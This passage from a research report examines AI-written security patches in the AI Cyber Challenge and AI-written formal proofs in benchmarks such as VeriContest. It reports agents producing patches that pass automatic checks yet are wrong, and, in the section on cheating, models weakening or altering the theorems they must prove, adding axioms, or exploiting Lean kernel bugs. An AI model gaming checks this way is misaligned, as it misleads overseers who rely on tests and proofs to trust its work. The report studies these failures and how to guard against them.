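A single input can prove that a program has a flaw, and anyone can check it by running the program. Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues describe an early version of Mayhem in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, and every bug it reported came with a working attack. Checking also makes unreliable methods useful, because a failed candidate wastes computing time but can't mislead anyone about the software. In the 2025 final, Team Atlanta's system produced 1,003 candidate attacks, of which 118 passed verification, according to the incomplete logs that Kim and colleagues analysed.

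A proof checker offers the same protection against bad proofs, so the two claims differ mainly in how hard their evidence is to find. An attack may be a few bytes long, while a proof has to account for everything the program can do.

The repaired `lookup` function has only two paths, which match the two cases of the proof in the first section. A symbolic execution tool can follow both, and its solver can confirm that neither reads outside the table. A tool that finds attacks can therefore also prove safety if it can cover every path, which is the difficult part.

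A loop usually makes that impossible:

```c
void copy(char *out, char *in, unsigned int len) {
    for (unsigned int n = 0; n < len; n++) out[n] = in[n];
}
```

This function has a different path for every value of `len`, more than four billion in all. A proof covers them all with one invariant, a statement that holds every time the loop body runs. Here the invariant is that `n` is less than `len`, so if `out` and `in` each have room for at least `len` characters, the function never reads or writes outside them.

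That condition depends on the code that calls `copy`, so the proof has to cover that code too, and perhaps its callers. In a large project, a person or program has to find a suitable condition for each function along the way and an invariant for each loop. A tester needs to find only one call in which `len` is too large.

Some automatic tools reason about all inputs at once, but they usually have to simplify the program to do so. The slides of *New Perspectives on Automated Vulnerability Discovery* describe Cyberdyne, a system that competed in the 2015 qualifying event but did not reach the final. They distinguish these over-approximating analyses from under-approximating ones like fuzzing. Over-approximating analyses include behaviour that can never occur, so they may warn about safe code, while under-approximating ones cover only some of the real behaviour and may miss flaws. A team that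 earned points from working attacks lost only a chance to score when it missed a flaw, but it gained nothing from a warning until someone turned it into an attack.

### What the rules rewarded

The rules gave teams little reason to do the extra work of a formal proof. In the 2016 final, a flawed program received full marks for security if no rival exploited it. Brumley explains that if a patch added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem might do better to keep the original, flawed program running.

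In 2025, a repair had to stop the attacks that the teams and organisers had found, and a proof that it would stop all others earned no extra points. Eight of the 48 scored challenges contained no planted flaw, and a system that proved one of them free of reachable crashes would have scored nothing for the proof.

One task in the 2025 final suited formal proof. The organisers asked teams to judge static analysis reports, five of which were false, and showing that a report is false means showing that no input triggers the flaw it describes. Teams that looked for matching attacks could not do this, because failing to find an attack does not show that none exists. Team Atlanta wrongly matched its attacks to two of the false reports. But perfect proofs about all five would have earned at most 5 points, and Team Atlanta won with 393.

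The contests also left little time for proof. Kim and colleagues give deadlines of six hours for a code change and 12 hours for a whole repository in the 2025 final, and submissions lost value as the deadline approached. Davidson lists finding and repairing flaws within seconds or minutes among the research challenges in 2016. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C, and Wireshark, the largest project in the 2025 final, is more than 500 times as long. These figures exaggerate the difficulty of proof, because the seL4 team also had to develop its methods and proved much more than the absence of crashes. Recent progress in automated proof has also reduced the effort required. Still, a team preparing for either contest could not reasonably have expected to prove whole projects safe in a few hours.

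The lack of a specification only partly explains the absence of proof. Nobody gave the teams a formal statement of what each program should do, so they could not have proved that a repair preserved all the intended behaviour. But the rule against reading or writing outside an array is the same for every C program, and a team could have used it as a specification without the organisers' help. For memory errors, the effort involved and the lack of any reward explain the absence of proof better. The Java flaws were harder to specify. Java checks array bounds as a program runs, so many of the planted Java flaws concerned other things, such as which files a program may open, and those rules vary from program to program.

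### Did any finalist use formal methods?

There is good evidence that the 2025 finalists did not rely on formal proof. Zhang and colleagues had at least two experts study each finalist's code, and their detailed list of techniques contains no proof assistant or program verifier. The closest technique listed is static analysis. Theori, for example, used Infer, a tool from Meta that grew out of research on proving programs safe. According to Trail of Bits, Theori used it to flag thousands of possible flaws, which language models then sorted through. The team treated Infer's reports as suggestions and did not take a lack of reports as evidence that code was safe.

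The evidence for 2016 is less complete. Published accounts of Mayhem, Xandra and Shellphish's Mechanical Phish describe systems that combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, but it is less certain that the other four finalists did not use formal proof.

Xandra used proof in its defences. Programs often jump to an address that they calculate as they run, and an attacker who can change the address can take control. Xandra's repaired programs marked the legitimate destinations and checked for the mark before each jump, which took processor time. According to Davidson's slides, the team used formal methods to prove some of these jumps safe and left those unchecked. Because slow programs lost points, removing a check could raise the score. Davidson reports that a rival got past Xandra's defences on only one program in one round. The slides do not give the number of jumps that the team proved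 safe, so the proofs' contribution is unknown.

Solvers also brought small proofs into systems that searched for attacks. When a solver finds that a path's conditions have no solution, it has proved that no input can follow that path, so the tool can stop exploring it. Mayhem found a third of its bugs with symbolic execution, so formal reasoning was useful in 2016 even though no one scored points for a proof. Its role was much smaller by 2025, when Team Atlanta was the only finalist that still used symbolic execution.

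### Where proof has paid

Outside the contests, proof has been most successful for software that is small, changes slowly, has a clear specification, and would do great damage if it failed. The seL4 proof shows that the C code of this operating system core meets its specification, given assumptions about the hardware and a small amount of other code. Every program on the machine depends on the core, so a large proof effort can be worthwhile.

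Another example is CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program does. Researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found errors in all of them. CompCert's errors were in parts the proof did not cover, and about six processor-years of testing found none in the verified parts.

Cryptography is also well suited to proof, because mathematicians have already defined what the code should compute and some mistakes affect so few inputs that random testing would almost never find them. Mozilla has included verified cryptographic code in Firefox since 2017.

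The 2025 projects were mostly much larger, and few had a formal specification. Some of their components, such as a routine that decompresses data or reads one file format, would have been more realistic targets for proof. The contest offered no points for proving such a component safe, although a proof could have ruled out all of its memory errors, including those no contestant found.

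## What does passing the tests show about a machine-written patch, and what would a proof add?

Passing the tests shows that a patch stops the tested attacks and preserves the tested behaviour. Experts who reviewed such patches by hand judged between a fifth and nearly half of them wrong, depending on which system wrote them. A machine-checked proof covers every input, so it could have exposed many of these errors, but not all. For some flaws, the hard part is stating what the proof should establish.

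### An experiment on the 63 planted flaws

Zhang and colleagues ran a laboratory test of repair alone, without the other tasks a contest system had to do. They gave two repair agents a working attack for every flaw planted in the 2025 final. One agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool. The other, MultiRetrieval, was a minimal agent from Team Atlanta's system that searches the code, writes a patch and tries again. Each agent also received the sanitizer's report and the crash stack, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed.

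An agent could produce up to three patches per run, and the researchers ran it three times on each flaw. A script built each patched program, replayed the attack and ran the project's functional tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed. Zhang and colleagues call a patch semantically incorrect if it passes every automatic check but the experts find it wrong.

The experts judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 passing patches wrong (38%), and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). These counts appear to include at most one patch per flaw, because the 33 and 31 patches that the experts accepted match the numbers of flaws the agents repaired. If so, Claude Code failed to repair 30 of the 63 flaws, and the automatic checks caught only 10 of those failures. MultiRetrieval failed to repair 32, and the checks caught 6.

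The wrong patches failed in several ways:

- Some suppressed the symptom. Several flaws made a program loop forever on a malicious file, and the agents often added a fixed limit on the number of passes. This ended the hang but left the mistake that caused it.
- Some were incomplete. XML documents can refer to outside files, which attackers use to read data they should not see. One patch tightened the XML settings in the PDF library PDFBox but left out a critical one.
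- Some changed the program's normal behaviour. A patch to the image library libavif stopped a crash but produced wrong colours at the edges, because the colour conversion for one pixel depends on its neighbours.
- Some introduced a new bug. In the network proxy shadowsocks-libev, an extra `break` statement made part of the encoding logic unreachable.

### Were the contest systems more accurate?

The best contest systems did better than either agent. In the final, 31 of Team Atlanta's 37 counted patches were accurate (83.8%), as were 19 of Trail of Bits' 24 (79.2%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that 16% to 21% of these teams' patches were semantically incorrect. But superseded patches also lowered the contest's accuracy rate, and wrong patches that no attack exposed were missed, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

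Zhang and colleagues associate higher patch accuracy with any of three checks: testing the patch against several proofs of vulnerability, fuzzing the patched program, or having a language model criticise the patch. Team Atlanta tested each patch against all the proofs it had before submitting, and Trail of Bits used up to 15 proofs for each sanitizer. Shellphish used up to 20 per flaw and then fuzzed the patched program for five minutes. All 11 of Shellphish's counted patches were accurate, although the particular challenges it patched may have helped.

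Checks and patch accuracy were only loosely related. Theori also tested its patches against all its proofs of vulnerability, but only 31.7% of them were accurate. The Texas A&M team used all three checks in some form and reached 23.3%. Both teams also submitted speculative patches, so we can't tell from the contest how much any single check helped.

### Newer agents and harder tests

Agents had improved by February 2026, when researchers at Georgia Tech gave the same 63 flaws to ten combinations of four agent programs and five newer models and reviewed all 630 results by hand. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best combination repaired about 45 flaws, and about 20% of its passing patches were wrong. The weakest repaired about 36, and about 40% of its passing patches were wrong. The comparison may understate the improvement, because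 each combination had a single run, while Claude Code's earlier total of 33 combined three runs.

The reviewers sorted 145 wrong patches by type, counting some under more than one. The largest group, 55 patches, changed or broke normal behaviour. Another 38 treated a symptom, and 28 added a check that was too weak. In one Wireshark challenge, many agents kept using a function that returns the packet length an attacker claims, not the length the program has verified. The reviewers disagreed about four patches.

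Stricter tests expose more errors in machine-written patches. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents, including the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, on 213 repair tasks in C and C++. The best three agents stopped the original attack in over 97% of tasks. When the researchers added fuzzer-generated attacks, the pass rate fell to between 75% and 82%. They then compared each patched program's behaviour on harmless inputs with that of a reference repair, and the rate fell to about half.

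Shen and colleagues deliberately made the tasks harder than average by choosing flaws whose correct repair lay outside the crash stack, because they had noticed that agents tend to edit the code where the crash appears. On an earlier benchmark, 81% of the patches from OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on the crash stack, as did 64% of its patches for flaws that the developers had repaired elsewhere.

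One such flaw was in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler should pack a function call's arguments into an array when there are 15 or more, but a wrong constant stopped it from doing so in one case. The part of mruby that runs the compiled code then treated the first argument as the array and read outside its memory. The developers corrected the constant. An agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but similar calls still crashed in other routines. If the first argument was itself an array, the program silently used its contents as the whole argument list.

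### Two claims about a patch

To call a patch wrong, a reviewer needs some idea of a correct one. Two claims cover most of it when the flaw makes a program commit a definite fault, such as reading outside a table:

```
repaired:   on every input, the new program does not commit the fault
preserved:  on every input where the old program did not commit the fault,
            the new program behaves as the old one did
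```

Passing the tests gives evidence for both claims on the inputs tested, and a proof-backed patch would come with a machine-checked proof of both. The second claim uses the old program as its specification, so nobody has to formally describe everything that curl or Wireshark should do.

The `lookup` function from the first section, in which the special key 3141592653 skipped the range check, illustrates the claims. The proof there already establishes the first claim for the good patch. For the second, the old function was safe on two kinds of input. If `i` is below 256, the old and patched versions both return `table[i]`. If `i` is 256 or more and the key is not the special one, both return 0.

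Suppose a competitor adds a line that returns 0 whenever the special key appears. No input can trigger the fault any more, and the patch passes any test that does not combine the special key with a valid position. The second claim fails because the old function returned `table[17]` for the special key and position 17, and the new one returns 0.

*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) uses a definition very close to the second claim and gives a real example from OpenSC, a set of smart card tools. The program converted a name to a number and used the number as an array position without checking whether it was too large. A wrong patch added that check but also reversed an earlier condition, so the program rejected every valid name. The patch still built, passed the project's tests and stopped the attack.

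To measure how often this kind of comparison helps, Sarker and Lahiri made 496 broken versions of correct patches, for instance by reversing a condition or shifting a limit by one. About half, 251, still stopped the known attack. They had a language model write harmless inputs that reached the patched code. Running the patched programs on these inputs and watching for crashes or build failures exposed 6% of the 251, while comparing their behaviour with the old program's exposed 64%. The errors were artificial, so the rates may differ for mistakes that agents really make.

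### When the old program is a bad guide

The comparison also flagged 18% of the correct patches, and Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29% of these false alarms to limitations of their tool. Developers sometimes deliberately change a program's behaviour on harmless inputs. In another OpenSC flaw, the code tested for success where it should have tested for an error. On success it released some memory and then used it, and on an error it carried on. The developers corrected the test, so the program now stops on an error. This repair is correct, but it makes the second claim false for every input that causes an error.

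The mruby flaw is a bigger problem for the definition. The old program apparently gave wrong answers on some inputs without crashing, and the second claim would require a patch to keep those answers. A patch that put guards at every possible crash site could satisfy both claims, but the developers' repair of the compiler would not. A contest could let competitors state the inputs on which their patch changes behaviour and prove that it changes nothing else. A person would then have to judge only the stated change.

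Judging whether a patch is correct may be hard even by hand. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an audit of 877 patches for ordinary software bugs. Generated tests found suspicious differences in behaviour between 260 of these patches and the developers' own. The auditors examined 77 of the 260 by hand, judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

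Some patches that reviewers reject would satisfy both claims. In the 2026 test, agents enlarged a buffer to prevent an overflow instead of correcting the miscalculation behind it. If the larger buffer is always big enough, the fault is gone and nothing else has changed, but a maintainer may still want the miscalculation corrected before someone else relies on it. A patch can also introduce a new bug without violating either claim. One patch to systemd caused a memory leak, which would violate the second claim only if "behaves" included memory use.

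### The endless loop

For a read outside a table, each run either commits the fault or does not. An endless loop is harder to define. The following function counts the records in a block of data, in which the first byte of each record gives its length:

```c
unsigned int count(unsigned char *buf, unsigned int len) {
    unsigned int pos = 0, records = 0;
    while (pos < len) {
        pos += buf[pos];
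        records++;
    }
    return records;
}
```

Suppose no block is longer than a million bytes. If a record's length field is 0, `pos` never advances and the loop never ends. A good patch exits the loop when it reads a zero length. Every other pass moves `pos` forward by at least 1, so the loop ends after at most `len` passes, which proves the first claim. The old function finished only on blocks where it read no zero length, and the new line does nothing on those blocks, which proves the second claim.

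An agent might instead stop the loop after 1,000 passes. This patch fails the second claim, because the old version counts 1,001 records in a block of 1,001 one-byte records and the new version counts 1,000. With a limit of a billion passes, both claims hold, because no block of a million bytes can hold a billion records and so the limit never affects a legitimate block. But a single zero byte would still make the program run a billion passes and report a billion records.

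Somebody has to strengthen the first claim to rule out this patch, for instance by requiring that the loop make at most `len` passes. They cannot get that limit from the old program.

Testers usually detect an endless loop by setting a time limit, but a time limit cannot distinguish an endless loop from a slow one. If the fault is "takes more than ten seconds", a large legitimate file that takes eleven seconds counts as a faulty input, and a patch may reject it without breaking the second claim. The set of faulty inputs also changes with the speed of the computer. If the fault is "never finishes", the proof requires knowing which inputs the old program finishes on, and Turing's theorem rules out a general method for deciding that.

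The 2025 final had four infinite loops, three in PDFBox and one in Apache POI. None of the contest systems or the two laboratory agents patched any of them. Zhang and colleagues explain that the repair systems relied heavily on crash stacks, and a timeout gives little indication of where the mistake is.

### Proving that two versions agree

Tools for checking the second claim existed long before the AI Cyber Challenge. An equivalence checker puts both versions into one program, gives them the same unknown input and uses a solver to look for a value on which they differ. For `lookup`, the combined program would be:

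```c
void compare(unsigned int key, unsigned int i) {
    assume(key != 3141592653 || i < 256);   /* the old version was safe */
    assert(old_lookup(key, i) == new_lookup(key, i));
}
```

For the good patch, the solver reports that no such value exists. For the patch that disables the special key, it returns a counterexample, such as that key with position 17. Sarker and Lahiri modelled part of their system on two tools of this kind: SymDiff, which Lahiri and others published in 2012, and UC-KLEE, which uses symbolic execution.

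Loops are the main obstacle, as they are for any proof about programs. Bounded verification avoids the problem by checking loops only up to a fixed number of passes. This covers every input that needs no more passes than that, far more than a test suite covers, but it can miss an error that appears only on a later pass. With a bound of 1,000 passes, a checker would find no difference between the old `count` and the version that stops after 1,000.

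A full proof needs an invariant that connects the two versions. For the good patch to `count`, the invariant is that `pos` and `records` have the same values in both versions after every pass. Such invariants are often easy to find when a patch changes only a few lines, because the two versions do nearly the same thing. If the changed function behaves the same as the old one on every input that did not cause the fault, the proof of the second claim does not have to cover the code that calls it.

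This makes patches a better target for proof than whole programs. The first claim may still depend on the callers, though, as it did for the `copy` function. The advantage also shrinks when a repair moves to a different part of the program or changes how the program stores data, because the two versions then have less in common.

Some recent repair systems use formal methods to check patches. *PathFix* (2025) uses symbolic execution to check a patch on the paths that led to the fault, then runs generated tests to check that the other paths still behave as before. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes a system in which a language model revises its code until a formal verifier accepts it. To guard against patches that change too much, the system compares the code's complexity before and after, based on the number of independent paths through it. This is a crude substitute for proving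 the second claim. Changing the limit in `lookup` from 256 to 255 would break the function for the last entry in the table without affecting its complexity. Both systems go further than ordinary testing, but neither proves that the old and new programs agree.

### Attacking the patch before accepting it

Without a proof, a judge can still search harder for counterexamples. The simplest way is to fuzz the patched program starting from the original attack, as Shellphish did. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) cautions that a patch can survive replayed attacks, developer tests and fuzzing while the defect remains reachable by another path.

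A judge can also compare several patches for the same flaw. Team Atlanta gave a language model a set of passing patches from different agents and had it choose the best. The chosen patches were correct at least as often as the best single agent's. Three candidates were usually enough, but selection cannot help when every candidate is wrong.

Other systems prepare stricter tests for each flaw. *EviRepair* (2026) draws up a list of legitimate inputs and variants of the attack, and a separate reviewing agent judges the patch without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. The list alone is not enough, because the same system writes both the list and the patch.

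In *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), one agent attacks a program, a second repairs it, and the first then looks for a different way to exploit the same vulnerability. Later patches must stop every attack that has worked. In 41% of runs across 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacking agent got past a patch that had stopped the original attack. The researchers also tested the final patches against attacks hidden from the agents. Of the hidden attacks that the official repairs stop, the final patches stopped 84.7%, compared with 78.1% for a single attempt by Claude Code.

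Iranmanesh and colleagues' main example is a patch written by people. The library plexus-utils, which Java build tools use to unpack archives, let an archive entry called `../escape.txt` write a file outside the target folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's path began with the folder's path, which stopped the reported attack. But if the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the path `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` also begins with those characters, so an attacker could still write into a neighbouring folder. The developers closed the gap more than nine years later.

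Attempting a proof would have revealed the gap only if the specification was right. Trying to prove that every accepted file lands inside the target folder would have failed because of the neighbouring folder. But a proof that every accepted path begins with the folder's path would have succeeded, because the faulty check enforced exactly that.

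## Can machines now write proofs about programs well enough to be scored on them?

Language models can now prove that short programs meet their specifications reliably enough for a contest to score the proofs, provided somebody else supplies the specifications. In October 2026, a Claude model did this for every program in a benchmark of 1,007 problems. When the benchmark came out in May, the best model proved about one in seven on its first attempt. But most of the programs were a few dozen lines long, and the benchmark's builders had left out problems they could not prove themselves. Nobody has shown anything similar for large C and Java projects like those in the AI Cyber Challenge.

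### VeriContest and its October solution

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) takes its problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, two websites that set programming puzzles and test the solutions. Each problem has an English description, a specification reviewed by experts, a program that the website accepted, and a proof. The programs are in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. The proofs are for Verus, a tool that uses an automatic solver to check claims about Rust programs. A typical problem has 33 lines of code, 26 lines of specification and 94 lines of proof.

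The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model overall in the original test, succeeded on its first attempt. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the figures for the original 946 problems. The other figures come from the revised benchmark.

| Task | Original, 946 problems | Revised, 1,006 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code from the description | 92.18% | 97.51% |
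| Write the specification from the description | 48.31% | 57.16% |
| Prove that given code meets a given specification | 13.95% | 13.82% |
| Do all three from the description | 5.29% | 6.76% |

First attempts understate the ability of a contestant who could run the checker and correct the proof. On a subset of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 48.5% when it had ten rounds to respond to error messages, and 20.5% when it had ten fresh attempts without them.

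Serbanuta and colleagues work at Asymptotic, a company that verifies code for customers, and were testing their own tool. It translates each program and its specification into Lean, which turned 1,007 problems into 1,325 theorems. AI agents then wrote the proofs. The researchers counted a proof as successful if it met three conditions:

- The agent had changed nothing except the proof.
- The proof used no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
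- Lean accepted the proof again in a fresh copy of the project.

An agent had three hours and 40 official checks per theorem, and could run Lean on drafts without limit. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem. It needed one official check for 71% of them and never more than seven.

These figures are not comparable with the 13.95%, because the agents used a newer model and had tools, worked examples and other accepted proofs to draw on. For a fairer comparison, Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten, so both the newer model and the feedback probably contributed. The Verus proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen them in training, whereas no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before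 the October run.

The benchmark may already be too easy to rank the best models. Two Claude and two GPT models proved all ten theorems in a sample at every effort setting, for $0.39 to $7.97 per theorem. A contest on these problems could rank such models only by cost or speed.

### One task from start to finish

One of the problems, Reverse Integer, asks for a function that reverses the digits of a signed 32-bit integer, so that 123 becomes 321 and −120 becomes −21. If the result does not fit in 32 bits, the function must return 0. The benchmark's Rust program works like this:

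```
reverse(x):
    if x is the smallest 32-bit integer, return 0
    cur = x without its sign
    res = 0
    while cur is not 0:
        d = last digit of cur
        if 10 × res + d does not fit in 32 bits, return 0
        res = 10 × res + d
        cur = cur without its last digit
    return res with the sign of x
```

Each pass of the loop moves the last digit of `cur` to the end of `res`. The specification defines the right answer using whole numbers of unlimited size, which cannot overflow. In ordinary notation, with d for the last digit of n:

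```
rev(n, r) = r                               if n = 0
rev(n, r) = 0                               if n > 0 and 10r + d > 2147483647
rev(n, r) = rev((n − d) / 10, 10r + d)      otherwise

for every 32-bit x:   reverse(x) = rev(x, 0)      if x ≥ 0
                      reverse(x) = −rev(−x, 0)    if x < 0
```

Let R be the value of `rev` for the starting value of `cur` and 0. The loop invariant in the accepted proof is:

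```
cur ≥ 0,   res ≥ 0,   rev(cur, res) = R
```

For 123, the pair (`cur`, `res`) goes through (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321), and `rev` gives 321 for all four. The proof then runs as follows:

1. At the start, `res` is 0, so the invariant holds by the definition of R.
2. If the next digit fits, a pass changes `cur` and `res` exactly as the third line of the definition does, so `rev(cur, res)` is still R.
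3. If the digit does not fit, the second line makes R equal to 0, and the function returns 0.
4. Every pass makes `cur` smaller, so the loop ends. Then `cur` is 0, the first line gives `res` = R, and the function restores the sign.

The code handles the smallest 32-bit integer separately because its positive counterpart does not fit. Both the code and the specification give 0 for it. Opus 5.5 wrote the full proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in two minutes, using three official checks. The benchmark's Verus proof, which the agent had not seen, uses nearly the same invariant.

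This specification follows the code closely, so if its writer had misread the puzzle the same way the programmer did, the proof would still have succeeded.

### Harder and more realistic tasks

*FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) starts from property-based tests that programmers had written for their own software. Each test states a rule, such as "sorting a list keeps all its elements", and a tool tries it on random inputs. The researchers collected 7,413 of these tests from 497 public Python repositories and had AI agents rewrite the code and the rules in Lean. This worked for 2,623 tests and produced 9,415 challenges, because the researchers kept several versions of many tests.

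Three models from earlier in 2026 attempted 100 challenges that another model had predicted would be easy and 100 that it had predicted would be hard. On average, they solved 70% of the first group and 49% of the second. Each proof is about the Lean version, which may differ from the original Python. In 41% of the challenges, the function under test is only a placeholder.

One challenge came from a program that stores public alerts under a reference, so a new alert replaces an older one with the same reference. The agent had not seen that code and wrote a Lean version that adds each alert to a list instead. The agent's theorem is true but misstates the property the programmer was testing.

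In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, report that their prover resolved 597 of the 600 tasks in NTP4VC, a benchmark drawn from industrial verification. Earlier provers had proved at most 3%. Because so few tasks remained unsolved, the researchers built a new benchmark called AEGIS. An agent wrote Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, and a tool called Aeneas translated them into Lean. The researchers ran both versions on the same inputs and kept the 2,045 of 2,356 programs whose outputs all matched.

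Another agent wrote 11,533 candidate specifications for these programs. The prover proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 (52.7%), with a limit of 30 minutes each. It proved 84% of the statements about edge cases but only 31% of explicit contracts, which state what a function requires and guarantees. The prover neither proved nor refuted the rest, and some of them may be false, since an agent wrote them.

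### How an entrant could cheat

A proof checker verifies only that a proof establishes its theorem, so the simplest way to cheat is to prove a weaker theorem. A model can also do this by accident. In one VeriContest problem, a program has to find the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program, but its specification required only that the answer contain two numbers. Verus accepted the proof and the program passed every test, but a function that always returned [0, 0] would also have met the specification.

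Xie and colleagues guard against this by testing each specification on wrong answers, about 2,250 per problem on average, which they make by breaking correct programs or altering correct outputs. A specification fails if it accepts any of them. They also check that its conditions on the input match those in the reference.

The same wrong answers exposed mistakes in the benchmark. Xie and colleagues corrected 132 of the 1,006 reference specifications, and they found 60 of the errors only after expert review, by testing the specifications against the wrong answers. The reference specification for the sorted-list problem had accepted −9 and −8 as positions in a list. They could not run this test on 152 specifications, so experts checked those by hand, and some errors may remain.

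A contest can avoid judging entrants' specifications by supplying the theorem and accepting only a proof, but it must then check that nobody changed the theorem. In VeriContest's proof task, 36% of GPT-5.5's failures came from altering the specification or the code. The supplied theorem can also be weak. For example, AEGIS includes a sorting program whose theorem requires only that it finish and return a list of the right length. A program that returned its input unsorted would satisfy this theorem, yet the proof for the real program added 307 lines.

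An entrant could also assume whatever is hard to prove. Lean lets users declare axioms, which it accepts without proof, and Verus has similar commands. Lean also has commands that rely on compiled code instead of the kernel, the small program that checks proofs. Serbanuta and colleagues' limit on axioms also excludes these commands.

| Benchmark or run | Guard against weak or altered specifications | Guard against added assumptions |
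|---|---|---|
| VeriContest | Wrong answers and a reference specification; in the proof task, no changes allowed | A Verus setting that forbids unproved claims |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | The theorem must match the original byte for byte | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| FVSpec | Supplied theorems, with an optional re-check by a separate tool | Records added axioms but does not fail the proof |
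| AEGIS | A separate agent writes the theorem, which is then fixed | Only axioms on an approved list |

FVSpec's rule on axioms is too weak for a contest with prize money, because a person would have to inspect every suspicious proof. The benchmark also uses its own axioms to represent databases, clocks and other outside systems, so the organisers would have to separate those axioms from any that an entrant adds.

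### Errors in the tools that everyone trusts

A bug in the checker can let a false proof through even when the theorem is fixed and extra axioms are banned. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof, produced with AI assistance, exploited an error in Lean's kernel. According to a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a formal report. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that made Lean mark a bogus proof of that theorem as checked. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, including the 4.32 version that Ganguly and colleagues used.

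Contest organisers can reduce this risk by running several independent checkers. Lean (2026) lists kernels written separately in C++, Rust and Lean itself. A false proof would then have to pass all of them. Organisers could also keep the proofs and recheck them after every repair to the software.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a proof to guarantee how the real program behaves, and it extends well beyond the kernel. Dougherty and colleagues cite the example of lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents built it and proved properties of it in Lean. One main theorem states that decompressing compressed data returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold if both functions left the data unchanged, but other proofs cover the compression format.

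In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), Kiran Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation from a verified Lean program and gave the code to a Claude agent with fuzzing tools. The agent ran the program about 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code, but did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. If a malicious file claimed a size of 2^64 − 1, the sum exceeded the largest 64-bit number and wrapped around to 23. The program could then write far more data than it had reserved memory for.

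The agent also found that a 156-byte file could crash the archive reader by specifying an enormous size. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader. The proofs about compression were still valid, but an attacker could have bypassed them through either flaw. A contest that accepted proofs about running software would therefore still need fuzzing, at least for the parts that the proofs assume are correct.

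### How far the results carry over to large C and Java programs

The new benchmarks give little direct evidence about large C and Java programs. VeriContest's longest program has 334 lines, while Wireshark has 4.9 million. The October run cost about five cents per line of code. At that rate, a run on Wireshark would cost roughly $230,000, but this estimate is probably far too low because the functions of a large program depend on one another.

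The way VeriContest's problems were chosen also makes the perfect score less impressive. Xie and colleagues screened 3,654 problems and excluded 2,294, mostly because Verus did not support something the solution needed or because the data structures were too complex. They dropped another 354 that neither an agent nor an expert could verify in the time allowed. AEGIS likewise leaves out hash tables and programs that keep information between calls, both of which are common in ordinary software.

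Rust also makes proofs easier. When one part of a safe Rust program can change a piece of data, no other part can access it. Aeneas relies on this rule to translate programs into mathematical functions. Two pointers in C, or two variables in Java, can refer to the same data, so a proof has to show that a change made through one does not break an assumption about the other. The AEGIS method would therefore need a different translation for C or Java.

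The results are more encouraging for small patches and individual components. The lean-zip agents replaced a C library with a Lean version instead of proving the original code correct. A project could do the same for other small parts that process untrusted data, though someone would still have to decide what to prove. Serbanuta and colleagues do not yet know how well their results will carry over to customers' code, where the specifications have to be written from scratch.

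## How do formal verification contests score proofs?

Organisers of verification contests have scored safety claims for two decades, mostly without asking for a complete machine-checked proof. They use tasks whose answers they already know, ask for evidence another tool can check, and deduct many points for a wrong claim.

### Hoare's verifying compiler

In 2003 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed building a verifying compiler as a grand challenge for computing research. Besides translating a program into machine code, as an ordinary compiler does, it would use automated reasoning to check the program's correctness against statements its programmers had written about what it should do. Hoare's list of the features of a good grand challenge included a clear test of success and competition between teams with clear criteria for who is winning.

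Researchers followed up with pilot projects. The first, in 2006, was to verify Mondex, a smart card for electronic cash. Its designers had proved its security by hand in the 1990s, and about eight research groups redid the proof with different tools. One group, using a system called KIV, found small errors in the handwritten proof. Two researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed a verified file system for spacecraft flash memory, and a later project started from a manufacturer's specification of a heart pacemaker.

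These projects had no score. Each group chose its own tool and how much of the system to verify, so people could compare the results only by reading the papers. Tools such as Verus, the Rust verifier described in the previous section, now do much of what Hoare wanted for suitable programs, but the pilot projects made it hard to measure progress towards that point. The following four contests make this easier.

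| Contest | Task | Answer | How organisers check it | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-COMP | Does this program have this property? | True or false, usually with a witness | Known answers, plus other tools that check the witness | 16 times the reward |
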